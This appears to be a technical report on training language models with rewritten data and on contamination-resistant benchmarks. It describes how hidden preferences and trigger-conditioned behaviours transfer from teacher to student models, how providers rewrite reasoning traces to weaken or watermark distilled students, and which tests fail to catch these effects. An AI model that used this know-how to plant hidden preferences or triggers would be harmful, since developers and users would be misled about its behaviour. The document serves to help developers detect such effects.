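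An LLM judge scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained words associated with the animal. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining pairs of requests and paraphrases, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained a second student on paraphrases by a neutral teacher, the same model without the system prompt.

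| Animal | Difference from the neutral teacher's student | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | below 0.001 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | below 0.001 |
| Owl | +3.6 | 0.131 |
| Elephant | +2.6 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | +2.1 | 0.026 |

The preference transferred even when the paraphrased sentences insulted the animal. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased statements such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies, its student named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the neutral teacher's student did. For eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults left its student's preferences almost unchanged, so frequent mentions of the animals don't explain the effect.

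Some accepted paraphrases may still differ in meaning from the originals. A second judge rejected about 2% of them, and no person checked the fidelity of the whole set. But Gisler and colleagues found only tiny traces of the teacher's preference. For example, the word "wave" occurred five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral ones, always in a suitable context. The teacher had softened or reversed the insults in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases.

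The p-values make the three smaller effects look much more certain than they are. Gisler and colleagues collected 10,000 answers per condition by asking a single student 50 questions 200 times each. The p-values therefore account for differences between questions but not between training runs. A second student trained on a new set of paraphrases might easily have scored a few points higher or lower. The dolphin and eagle results are more convincing because they are larger and because each appeared with both kinds of sentence.

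The experiment's rewriter was also told to fill its answers with love for dolphins, an instruction few developers would give. If the teacher is an unmodified copy of the student's base model, the student already has whatever preferences the teacher has. The risk is greater when somebody has changed the teacher. A company might fine-tune one copy of a model to promote its products, then use it to paraphrase training data for another copy.

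### Does it happen only with LoRA?

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Instead of changing a weight matrix W₀ directly, the developer freezes it and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here r is the *rank*, which limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α scales the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 trains 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

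Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number sequences at a range of LoRA ranks. Transfer rose and then fell as rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. If that were true in general, a developer could avoid the problem by fine-tuning all the weights.

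In November, Feng and colleagues showed that the inverted U came from using one *learning rate* (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, students with the lowest ranks picked up the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

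More data removed most of that difference. With 500,000 sequences, the cat preference transferred strongly at every LoRA rank tested and under full fine-tuning. With a million sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, a fully fine-tuned student named the owl 86% of the time. Repeating a small set of sequences did not have the same effect as adding new ones. LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier but isn't necessary for it.

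Standard ways of limiting how far fine-tuning changes a model also strengthened the transfer. One rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences showed no preference for cats, but adding a penalty on large weights raised its preference to 78%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a general preference for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of sequences, so anything that favours simple changes makes it more likely.

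Feng and colleagues' main results are close to a worst case, because for each student they chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. A developer would normally choose the rate at which the student best predicts new examples of the training data. When they chose the rate that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs mostly didn't.

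The other main finding of Nief and colleagues is that transfer depends on the system prompt. They trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under one of three system prompts, then tested each student under all three. These are the shares of answers that named the wolf at rank 32:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
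|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| The same, but naming ChatGPT and OpenAI | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The preference is strong only when the student is tested with the system prompt used in training. Training probably had little effect on the 19.9% and 18.8% under the ChatGPT prompt, since the two students scored almost the same despite having different training prompts. This doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues, who tested their students under the same default prompt as in training. A hidden preference may therefore disappear when a developer deploys the student with a new system prompt. A developer who tests without the training prompt may also miss the preference, which could return if a customer later restores that prompt.

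These results make the paraphrase experiment hard to interpret. Gisler and colleagues trained their students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method. With number sequences, full fine-tuning on only 10,000 examples would probably have had little effect, so the service may well use LoRA or some other constraint, but paraphrases could behave differently. Gisler and colleagues also didn't vary the system prompt at evaluation. Customers of such a service can't choose the LoRA rank or inspect the weights, so they have to test the finished student under the system prompts they will use in deployment.

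### A stronger teacher from another family

Most developers who train on rewritten data use a different model to rewrite it from the one they train, and the evidence for hidden transfer between different models is weaker. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. Depending on the settings, the Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of answers. The Llama student named it in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

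A shared base model makes a large difference but isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for trees and colours transferred between smaller models with different initial weights, pretraining text or architectures. The transfer was statistically significant in each case when the researchers pooled all six preferences, but not for every preference separately.

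A preference can pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers, apparently because the text contains clues that a reader could find. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier dataset in which a teacher that favoured Catholicism answered everyday questions. An LLM judge had already removed answers that showed the preference, but about one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". Feng and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash judge a sample of these answers again, and it rejected about half of those containing such a word and 2% of the rest. They then generated new data and filtered it with Gemini. A rank-1 student trained on the new data named Catholicism about half as often as one trained on the original data, though they ran the comparison only once.

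Nobody seems to have repeated the dolphin experiment with a teacher and student from different families, or with a teacher much stronger than its student. For a developer who uses a large proprietary model to rewrite data for a small open one, slanted wording and inherited errors seem a bigger risk than preferences that don't show in the text. Models from the same family don't necessarily share a base model. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote the code in SwallowCode and Llama-3.1-8B was trained on it, but the two models differ in size, so they can't have started from the same weights.

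### Reasoning that a provider has altered

A provider may also change its model's output on purpose. Developers often train students on *reasoning traces*, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can have a second model rewrite these steps before sending them to the customer. The final answer stays correct and the steps still make sense, but the rewritten traces are much less useful for training. In the paper's experiments, the accuracy of students trained on them fell by up to 61.3%, and stronger students lost more than weaker ones.

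A provider can use a similar rewrite to mark a student. It adds a chosen association to the traces, and the student learns it. The provider can then question a suspected student to see whether the association comes up. Ma and colleagues report almost no false alarms.

Checking final answers won't reveal either kind of alteration, because the answers are right. Comparing the student with an undistilled model would expose severe weakening but not necessarily a mark. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), students trained on marked traces did as well as one trained on clean traces on two mathematics benchmarks, and all of them did much better than the original model.

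None of this shows which providers alter their traces. A developer with permission to train on a hosted model's reasoning could ask the provider, and could train a small student on a few thousand traces before paying for millions. For comparison, the developer could train a second student on solutions to the same problems from an open model run on its own machines. If the hosted model solves more of the problems than the open model but its student does much worse than the other student, the traces may have been altered, though they may also be too long or too terse for a small student to learn from.

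### Comparing several students

A developer can't tell from one student whether a habit came from the rewriter, the source data or the base model. The most informative test is to train several students that differ only in their training text, and compare each with the student trained on the actual rewrites:

| Comparison student | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Trained on the source items as they were | The effect of rewriting as a whole |
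| Trained on a neutral teacher's rewrites | The effect of the teacher's system prompt or fine-tuning |
| Trained on rewrites by a model from another family, with the same rewriting prompt | Habits specific to the rewriter |

The neutral teacher is the same rewriter without the suspect system prompt or fine-tuning. If a developer used an off-the-shelf model with no special system prompt, that model is already neutral, and the other two comparisons are enough.

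SwallowCode's renamed functions would probably appear in every student trained on rewrites, because the rewriting instruction caused them, but not in the student trained on the source data. The preference for dolphins would appear only in the student under test. The habit of opening with "Certainly!" might appear in both the student under test and the neutral teacher's student, but not in the student whose rewriter came from another model family.

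The students need the same source items, the same number of training tokens and the same settings. Using only items for which every rewriter produced an accepted variant is safest, because the effects of gaps left by one rewriter's refusals could be mistaken for a difference in style. The students also need the base model and training method planned for the real run. A LoRA pilot may exaggerate a hidden preference that full fine-tuning would hardly transfer, and a pilot with 10,000 examples may not reveal one that appears with 500,000.

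One student of each kind isn't enough. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected subliminal learning much more than the seed used in training. Each repeat should therefore start with a new set of rewrites. Suppose that a company's rewriter has a system prompt promoting a spreadsheet program, and the developer trains five students on its rewrites and five on a neutral teacher's:

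| Teacher | Share of answers recommending the program, five students | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With the promotional prompt | 12%, 19%, 15%, 22%, 17% | 17% |
| Neutral | 9%, 14%, 11%, 8%, 13% | 11% |

The difference is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11. If the developer had trained only one student of each kind, collected 10,000 answers from each and got the same two averages, the usual formula would have given an interval of about 5 to 7. That is far too narrow, because the formula leaves out how much the students differ from run to run.

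A developer should also test each student with the system prompt from training, with no system prompt, and with the one planned for deployment. The test should include ordinary tasks as well as direct questions about the habit, because Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's animal in everyday answers. For code, some tasks should require unusual function names, since a test that accepts any name won't show whether the student follows a specified interface.

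A developer can look for habits that nobody has predicted by giving a language model unlabelled outputs from two groups of students and asking it to describe the differences. Sun and colleagues used LLM judges in a similar way to describe the styles of chat models. The descriptions are only suggestions, so the developer should count how often each supposed habit appears in a fresh set of outputs before accepting that it exists.

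Even this will miss behaviour that depends on a trigger nobody tries. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Some students trained to match the teacher's token probabilities on number sequences picked up the same behaviour. They still answered in English when a question contained a man's name or no name, so a tester who used only such questions would have missed it.

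## Whether rewriting a benchmark removes the advantage of having seen it

A researcher who suspects that a model has memorised the pencil problem and its answer, 13, might test it on the crayon version instead, hoping that it can no longer answer from memory. A model that never saw the problem should still do as well on the new wording as on the old. Experiments with deliberately contaminated models suggest that it is hard to achieve both, because a light rewrite leaves most of the advantage in place and a heavy one tends to produce a different test.

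### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Some researchers have counted a rewritten benchmark as a success if a contaminated model scores lower on it than on the original. Others have required the score to fall to that of a clean model, one that never trained on the test. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that both standards can mislead because they compare only total scores. They propose comparing results question by question instead.

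Let D be the original benchmark and Dˢ the version produced by a rewriting strategy S. Let M be a clean model and Mᴰ the same model after training on D. R(M, D) is the list of M's results on D, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one, and H is the share of questions on which two such lists differ. Then

Fidelity(S) = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, Dˢ))

Resistance(S) = 1 − H(R(M, Dˢ), R(Mᴰ, Dˢ)).

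Fidelity is high if the clean model gets the same questions right in both versions. Contamination resistance is high if training on the original test does not change results on the new version. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives a fidelity of 1 but may give poor resistance. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give high resistance but low fidelity.

Here is an example with ten questions, in which the contaminated model got all ten right in their original wording:

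| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Clean model, rewritten test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Contaminated model, rewritten test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

The rewrite's fidelity is only 0.4, because the clean model's result changed on six questions. Its resistance is 0.6, because the two models differ on four questions of the new test. Judged by accuracy alone, the rewrite would look perfect, since it brings the contaminated model down from 100% to the clean model's 60%.

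Errors also cancel like this in practice. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that leave the test unchanged and interfere with how a contaminated model generates its answers. One of them, LNE-blocking, brought a Llama 2 model's average chance of solving a GSM8K problem to within about 2 percentage points of the clean model's. But it left the chance too high on some problems and pushed it too low on others, with an average error per problem of nearly 19 points.

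### Twenty strategies on five benchmarks

Sun and colleagues began with 14 open models and dropped four that showed signs of having seen the benchmarks. The remaining ten had 3 to 34 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, the school science test ARC-Challenge, and RepliQA, which asks about fictional people and places.

The researchers contaminated every model on every benchmark in two ways, both of which trained the model on each test item three times. The mild version mixed the test items with 20,000 ordinary instruction examples, while the intensive version used only the test items. GPT-4o then applied 20 rewriting strategies to the benchmarks. Eleven made a single change, such as swapping in synonyms or translating the question into Chinese, five combined several changes, and four wrote a new question on the same subject with a new answer.

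These are some of the results, averaged over the ten models, with resistance measured after intensive contamination:

| Change to the test | Fidelity, MMLU | Resistance, MMLU | Fidelity, GSM8K | Resistance, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.737 |
| Meaningless web address added | 0.948 | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.738 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| ITD (added scenario, new syntax, synonyms, reworded options) | 0.836 | 0.877 | 0.811 | 0.771 |
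| MPA (the same, plus extra wrong options in a new order) | 0.686 | 0.889 | 0.790 | 0.761 |
| New question testing recall of the same subject | 0.655 | 0.965 | not tested | not tested |

GSM8K has no answer options, so there ITD and MPA changed only the question.

Without rewriting, the clean and contaminated models differed on 14.8% of MMLU questions. MPA reduced this difference by about a quarter, to 11.1%, but it also changed the clean model's result on 31.4% of the questions. ITD and MPA were significantly more resistant to contamination than the original test on some benchmarks, including MMLU. None of the 16 strategies meant to preserve meaning was significantly more resistant on all five benchmarks, and none combined high fidelity with high resistance. The four strategies that produced new questions were significantly more resistant on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them,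 but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77.

Requiring a significant gain on every benchmark is a strict standard. Mild contamination raised two of the models' ARC-Challenge scores by less than a point, so rewriting could remove very little advantage there. The sizes of the gains are more informative, and they are mostly small for the strategies that preserve meaning.

The exact resistance figures are less reliable for two reasons. The clean models hadn't trained on the 20,000 instruction examples, so some of the differences under mild contamination may come from ordinary fine-tuning. The "clean" models may also have seen some of the tests already. *Infini-gram mini* classes 27.7% of MMLU questions and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge questions as dirty in one public web corpus. Phi-3-medium only just passed one of the three screening tests on MMLU, with a p-value of 0.050 when anything below 0.05 counted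 as a sign of contamination. Earlier exposure would make the measured advantage too small, but it is less likely to change which strategies did best.

### Why light and heavy rewrites fail in opposite ways

A model that has learned a test item doesn't need the exact wording to recall the answer. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, trained models on a small set of leaked questions, each repeated three times, and then tested them on paraphrases they had never seen. They also trained clean models on the same amount of data without the leaked questions. On TruthfulQA, the contaminated Llama 3 model scored 98.6% on the leaked questions and 98.1% on the paraphrases, on which the clean model scored 46.7%. Rewriting the leaked questions with ITD lowered the contaminated model's score only to 94.3%, and it made no difference for a Mistral model.

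Rewording a factual question does not remove the advantage of having seen it. A model that learned from a leaked test that Canberra is the capital of Australia can use that fact however the question is worded. In a sense this is real knowledge, like that of a student who learned the fact from last year's exam. Removing the advantage requires asking about something else, which may also change the result of a model that never saw the test.

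Heavy rewrites change what the question asks. One chemistry question in Sun and colleagues' study asks for the products of the reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, and the rewrite asks how they compare with the products of other neutralisation reactions. Remembering the old answer is now less useful, but the question is also much harder. MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about voting in the United States, which made the original reference answer wrong. Strategies that write a new question can also supply a wrong answer. For example, GPT-4o marked one definition of "morally wrong" as correct, but a human expert chose a different one.

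Resistance can also be high because the new questions are too easy. If both models answer nearly all of them correctly, they will agree on nearly every question, whether or not one model had an advantage on the old test.

### Does fidelity punish ordinary noise?

Models often answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so some results would change even without a rewrite. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the probability that exactly one of two independent attempts is correct is 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. Hou and colleagues tested a clean Llama 2 model twice on the same GSM8K questions, with one answer per question each time, and its results differed on 19% of them. A rewrite that changed nothing would therefore get a fidelity of about 0.81.

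This is a serious objection to measuring fidelity from single random answers, but it doesn't seem to explain the low scores here. For multiple-choice tests, Sun and colleagues took the option the model rated most probable, which involves no random choice. On GSM8K, translating the questions into Chinese and back changed only 1.5% of results, so random variation can't have been large there either.

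Models are also sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. Adding a meaningless web address changed 5.2% of the clean models' results on MMLU and 11.5% on GSM8K. Substituting synonyms changed only slightly more, 6.5% and 13.6%. Differences in fidelity between light edits are therefore weak evidence of which edits preserve meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also reports that models often succeed on a paraphrase after failing the original, which a loss of memorisation can't explain. But MPA changed 31.4% of results on MMLU, six times as many as the web address did.

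To reduce the effect of random variation, a researcher can sample many answers to each question and compare the model's success rates on the two versions. With 50 answers per question, the average difference between Hou and colleagues' two runs fell from 0.190 to 0.041. If that takes too much compute, the researcher can at least run the clean model twice on the original test and report how often the two runs give different results.

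Sampling doesn't help when the clean model fails almost every question. RepliQA asks about fictional people, so the clean models had little chance of knowing the answers. One of them can have scored at most about 7%, since contamination raised its accuracy by 93 points. Translation into Chinese seems to do well on this benchmark, with a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.959 after intensive contamination. But a rewrite that made every question impossible would also get high fidelity with such a model, and high resistance if the contaminated model failed the rewritten questions too. Hou and colleagues therefore group questions by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight.

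### CodeMorph

With code, it is easier to change the text a lot without changing what the program does. *CODEMORPH* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a GPT-4 model to apply 26 kinds of edit meant to preserve behaviour, including renaming functions, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, adding loops that never run, and moving a condition into its own function. The target model was StarCoder, whose developers published its training data, so the researchers could choose programs it had certainly seen.

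A single edit made little difference. On 52 versions of two programs, each with one edit, StarCoder still completed 94.3% of the missing code correctly. CodeMorph therefore applies many edits in sequence. It starts by renaming functions and variables, then tries one edit from each of six categories. After each edit, it computes

similarity = 0.5 × s₁ + 0.5 × s₂,

where s₁ measures how much of the text is unchanged and s₂ comes from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs. It keeps the edit only if the code has become no more similar to the original. It then chooses the category of the next edit with probability

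Pᵢ = exp(gᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/T),

where gᵢ is the fall in similarity that category i produced when CodeMorph last tried it. The process stops after 15 rounds or when similarity reaches 0.2.

The constant T controls how strongly the choice favours categories that have worked. Rao and colleagues set it to 2, which makes the six categories almost equally likely. If one category has reduced similarity by 0.3 and the other five haven't reduced it at all, its probability is 19%, against 16% for each of the others. Most of the benefit probably comes from discarding the edits that don't help.

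CodeMorph checks that an edit preserves behaviour by compiling the code (or checking the syntax, for Python) and asking three other models whether the two versions are equivalent, at least two of which have to agree. The researchers then read all 100 finished programs, 20 for each of five languages, and found four faulty ones in Java and up to three in each of the other languages. Between 4% and 16% of the programs that had passed the automatic checks were therefore wrong, and the researchers had these rewritten. Nobody ran the old and new versions on the same inputs, so some differences may remain.

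StarCoder then filled in one, three or five missing lines in each program, and people judged whether the result did the same thing as the original. On average, StarCoder's accuracy was 24.67 percentage points lower on the rewritten code. The largest drop was for single lines of Python, from 80% to 35%.

Rao and colleagues conclude that CodeMorph mitigates data leakage, but they can't show this without testing a model that had never seen the original code. Such a model might also have done worse on the rewritten code, because loops that never run and variables that nothing uses make a program harder to follow. Other edits made the task easier. Once a complicated condition is in its own function, a model can fill the gap by calling that function instead of writing the condition, which is a form of answer leakage. In some of the Java tasks, StarCoder failed on the original code but succeeded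 on the rewritten code.

*RustMizan* (2026) includes the missing comparison. It is a benchmark of 42 real security flaws in Rust programs, and it edits the programs with standard Rust tools instead of a language model. A renaming tool, for example, updates every reference to a function throughout a project. The researchers checked the edits by running the test suites of established Rust projects before and after. On the benchmark, the edits caused no overall drop that would suggest contamination in four large models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Open models that the researchers had trained on the original programs scored much higher on those programs and fell significantly on the edited ones. This is much better evidence that edits to code can remove a memorised advantage, but the size of the fall doesn't show whether each result returned to what it would have been without contamination.

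### Alternatives to rewriting

A program can fill a template with new numbers and compute the new answer, as in the version of Lena's problem that has 15 pencils in each box. The problem still tests the same skill as long as the new numbers are about as easy to work with as the old ones. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) uses Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A program can generate new ciphers of the same difficulty indefinitely.

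Rewriting a question so that its answer changes can make a contaminated model score too low. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) changed the meaning of questions about images. A clean model's score rose from 44.2% to 52.0%, while a contaminated copy's fell from 55.8% to 32.7%. The contaminated copy then scored 19 points below the clean model, perhaps because it kept giving the old answers. A model can also be trained on the template used to write the variants.

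Newly written questions avoid the old items altogether, but good ones are expensive. Sun and colleagues report that the 448 questions in the science benchmark GPQA cost over $120,000, or about $270 each. New questions may also be harder than the old ones. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) point out in *DyCodeEval* that a lower score could then mean either a weaker model or a harder test.

One compromise is to have a language model put a new story around an existing programming problem and keep the solution and tests. For example, a task to split a string into words becomes one about processing social media posts for a recommendation system. Using 50 settings with 50 contexts each gives about 2,500 combinations per problem, so the text is unlikely to repeat. But the algorithm stays the same, so a model that learned it from the original benchmark can still use it.

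Language models can also write entirely new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested such questions for contamination by hiding one of the wrong options and checking whether models could reproduce it. Models could do so less often than on existing benchmarks. This test detects memorised wording, but it can't show that the marked answers are correct.

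A contaminated model may have an advantage even on new questions if they are written in the same style as the leaked ones. Chai and colleagues tested their models on MMLU questions that had not been leaked. The contaminated Llama 3 model scored 66.9%, against 54.9% for the clean one. On TruthfulQA the gap was far larger, 92.8% against 45.2%, perhaps because the correct options have a cautious style that a model can learn to recognise. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same kind of advantage on unseen murder mysteries.

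A benchmark's owner can keep the questions secret and publish only scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, does this but releases a few examples that are not in the live test. When the questions are secret, outsiders can't check them or fully reproduce the results. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because anyone who tests a hosted model has to send the questions to its provider.

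A secret test removes only one source of unfair advantage. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list four others. The model may have read the documents the questions were based on, or learned the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. It may have been trained on questions that follow the same pattern, or it may find the answers during the test, for example in files left in the test environment. Reusing a secret test also causes problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that developers gradually select methods that happen to suit a popular benchmark, even if they never see the items.

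Combining these approaches makes sense where the subject allows it. An evaluator could keep a set of templates private, generate new values for each round of testing, and run the models without web access. For factual subjects, where no formula supplies the answer, there seems to be no easy substitute for having experts write new questions.

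## Interpreting a change in score on rewritten items

Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 74% after a stronger model has reworded them. The drop could be a sign of contamination, meaning the model had memorised answers, or of poor robustness, meaning unfamiliar wording confuses it. At least five other things can also change the score, and some may raise it while others lower it.

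| Possible cause | Usual direction | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost memorisation | Down | Give both versions to a similar model that never saw the test, and subtract its change in score |
| Sensitivity to wording | Either | Use several valid rewordings of equal difficulty, and compare the changes with those between repeated runs of the original |
| Invalid variants | Down | Have people check the variants without seeing the model's answers, then rescore both versions without the bad items |
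| Changed difficulty, including leaked hints | Either | Have people who haven't seen the items solve one version or the other |
| Wording that suits the rewriter's own family | Up for that family | Have two families rewrite the same items, and test both families on both sets |
| Scoring errors | Either | Have a person mark a sample of answers to both versions |
| Run-to-run noise | Either | Run the original test at least twice |

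A change in difficulty affects careful human readers as well as models, which distinguishes it from sensitivity to wording. The convoluted version of the pencil problem is harder for anybody, but a few extra spaces should make no difference to a careful reader.

No single control is enough to explain a change in score. If the target model's score falls by 6 points and a clean model's falls by 4, memorisation of the original items explains about 2 points of the target's drop, provided the rewrite otherwise affects both models equally. The other 4 points could come from bad variants, harder questions or unfamiliar wording, and this comparison can't separate these causes.

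### Run-to-run noise

Researchers often set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most probable next token, which is called *greedy decoding*. This removes deliberate randomness, but the output can still vary. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered the same prompt alone and in batches of identical prompts. The output in a batch of eight diverged from the single-prompt output at the 58th token, but the outputs in batches of 32 and 128 matched it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy under greedy decoding also varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size.

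Computers round the results of their calculations, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and the batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Storing numbers at higher precision reduces the problem.

Repeating the unchanged test shows how large the noise is. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) did this for models that use images to rate a robot's progress on an instruction, repeating the same question ten times for each of 300 combinations of images and instruction. The ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, so noise can explain very little of the variation between paraphrases.

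To attribute a change in score to a particular kind of edit, a researcher needs a second baseline, the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested edits to medical prompts, such as making the patient sound uncertain. Fourteen of the effects were larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Rewording alone could explain those 12, so features such as the patient's uncertainty may have had no effect.

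Noise can also look like a fall in ability if researchers retest only the items that the model got right. A model with a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly gets about 450 right. If the researchers then ask those 450 again in the same words, it gets about 405 right, which looks like a 10% loss. Any statistic about "correct answers lost to rewording" includes some of this effect.

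### BenchDrift's Worst, Reported and Best scores

In August 2026, Thakur and colleagues published results from BenchDrift for eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard. The paper reports an average of 20.2 variants per problem after validation, with a range of 3 to 92, but elsewhere gives the average as about 13.

The paper gives three scores for each model. *Reported* is the ordinary accuracy on the original wording. *Worst* counts a problem only if the model answers the original and every variant correctly, and *Best* counts it if the model answers at least one version correctly. These are some of the results on GSM8K, in per cent:

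| Model | Worst | Reported | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 87.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 |

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, Best and Worst are 74.7 points apart.

Worst scores need careful interpretation because answering every version correctly is a demanding standard. If a model fails each variant with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, it has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right (0.95²⁰). Phi-4 kept 41% of its correct answers through every variant (38.2/93.4), which an independent failure rate of about 4.4% per variant would produce. The real rate is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster on the same difficult problems. Still, a Worst score of 38.2% is compatible with a model that handles the large majority of rewordings correctly.

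Bad variants accumulate in the same way. With a residual invalid rate of 2.3%, the chance that at least one of a problem's 20 variants is bad is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%. If every answer to a bad variant counted as wrong, a perfect model would have a Worst score of about 63%.

Best scores are too generous for the opposite reason. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 tries. The eight models' Best scores on MMLU, all between 89.6% and 97.0%, are therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

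Both scores also depend on the number of variants, so it's unsafe to compare them between benchmarks with different numbers. The average accuracy over all variants doesn't have this problem. A researcher who wants a worst-case score could also ask the original question 21 times and calculate Worst from those answers. The difference between the two Worst scores would be a fairer measure of how much the wording matters.

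Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain when problems are reworded, while weak models sometimes gain more than they lose. This largely follows from the models' starting scores. A model that scores 95% has 19 correct answers it could lose for every wrong one it could correct. The pattern therefore appears even for models that wording doesn't affect. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of correctly answering any version of any problem. Given 100 problems with 20 variants each, it would get at least one variant wrong for 79 of the 90 problems it first answered correctly, and at least one variant right for all 10 of the others. By the same count, a model with a 30% chance would lose 30 and gain about 70.

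### A variant with the facts missing

Comparing kinds of rewrite is more informative, since the same noise and scoring apply to all of them. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was split into a series of smaller questions, about four times the 11.7% they lost when whitespace was added. Whitespace can hardly change what a problem means, so the 11.7% serves as a rough baseline for noise, scoring errors and sensitivity to layout.

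However, the paper's example of such a split suggests that some of these variants are invalid. In the source item, the first book is 31 mm thick and the second is 50 mm. The third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first, so the total is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm. The variant begins, "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?", followed by questions about the third book's thickness and, after an ellipsis, the total. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, and the paper counts this as a failure caused by the wording.

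As printed, the variant contains no measurements, so Phi-4's reply would be correct, though the missing part may contain them. But the first question asks for the 5 mm that the source states, which suggests that the rewriter replaced the facts with questions about them. If so, the validator accepted an unanswerable problem, and an unknown share of the 48.9% could have the same cause. Thakur and colleagues have released their variants, so anyone could estimate that share by reading a hundred of these cases and counting the unanswerable ones.

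Other details suggest that some variants are invalid. The list of transformations includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which can easily change a problem's meaning. Another version of the book problem replaces "second" with "next" and "third" with "following", so "the following book" is 5 mm thinner than "the next book". Phi-4 still answered 188 mm, but a reader could reasonably be unsure which book is which.

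Models lost 19.6% of their correct answers when a variant was about as long as its source, 28.9% when it was shorter and 34.7% when it was more than twice as long. Thakur and colleagues use this to argue that the changes don't come from problems simply becoming easier. That seems right, but the figures are also consistent with short variants losing facts and long ones adding confusing material.

They tried to rule out errors by their own instruments by repeating the experiment with different models as rewriter, validator and judge:

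| Rewriter | Validator | Judge | Problems lost on at least one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
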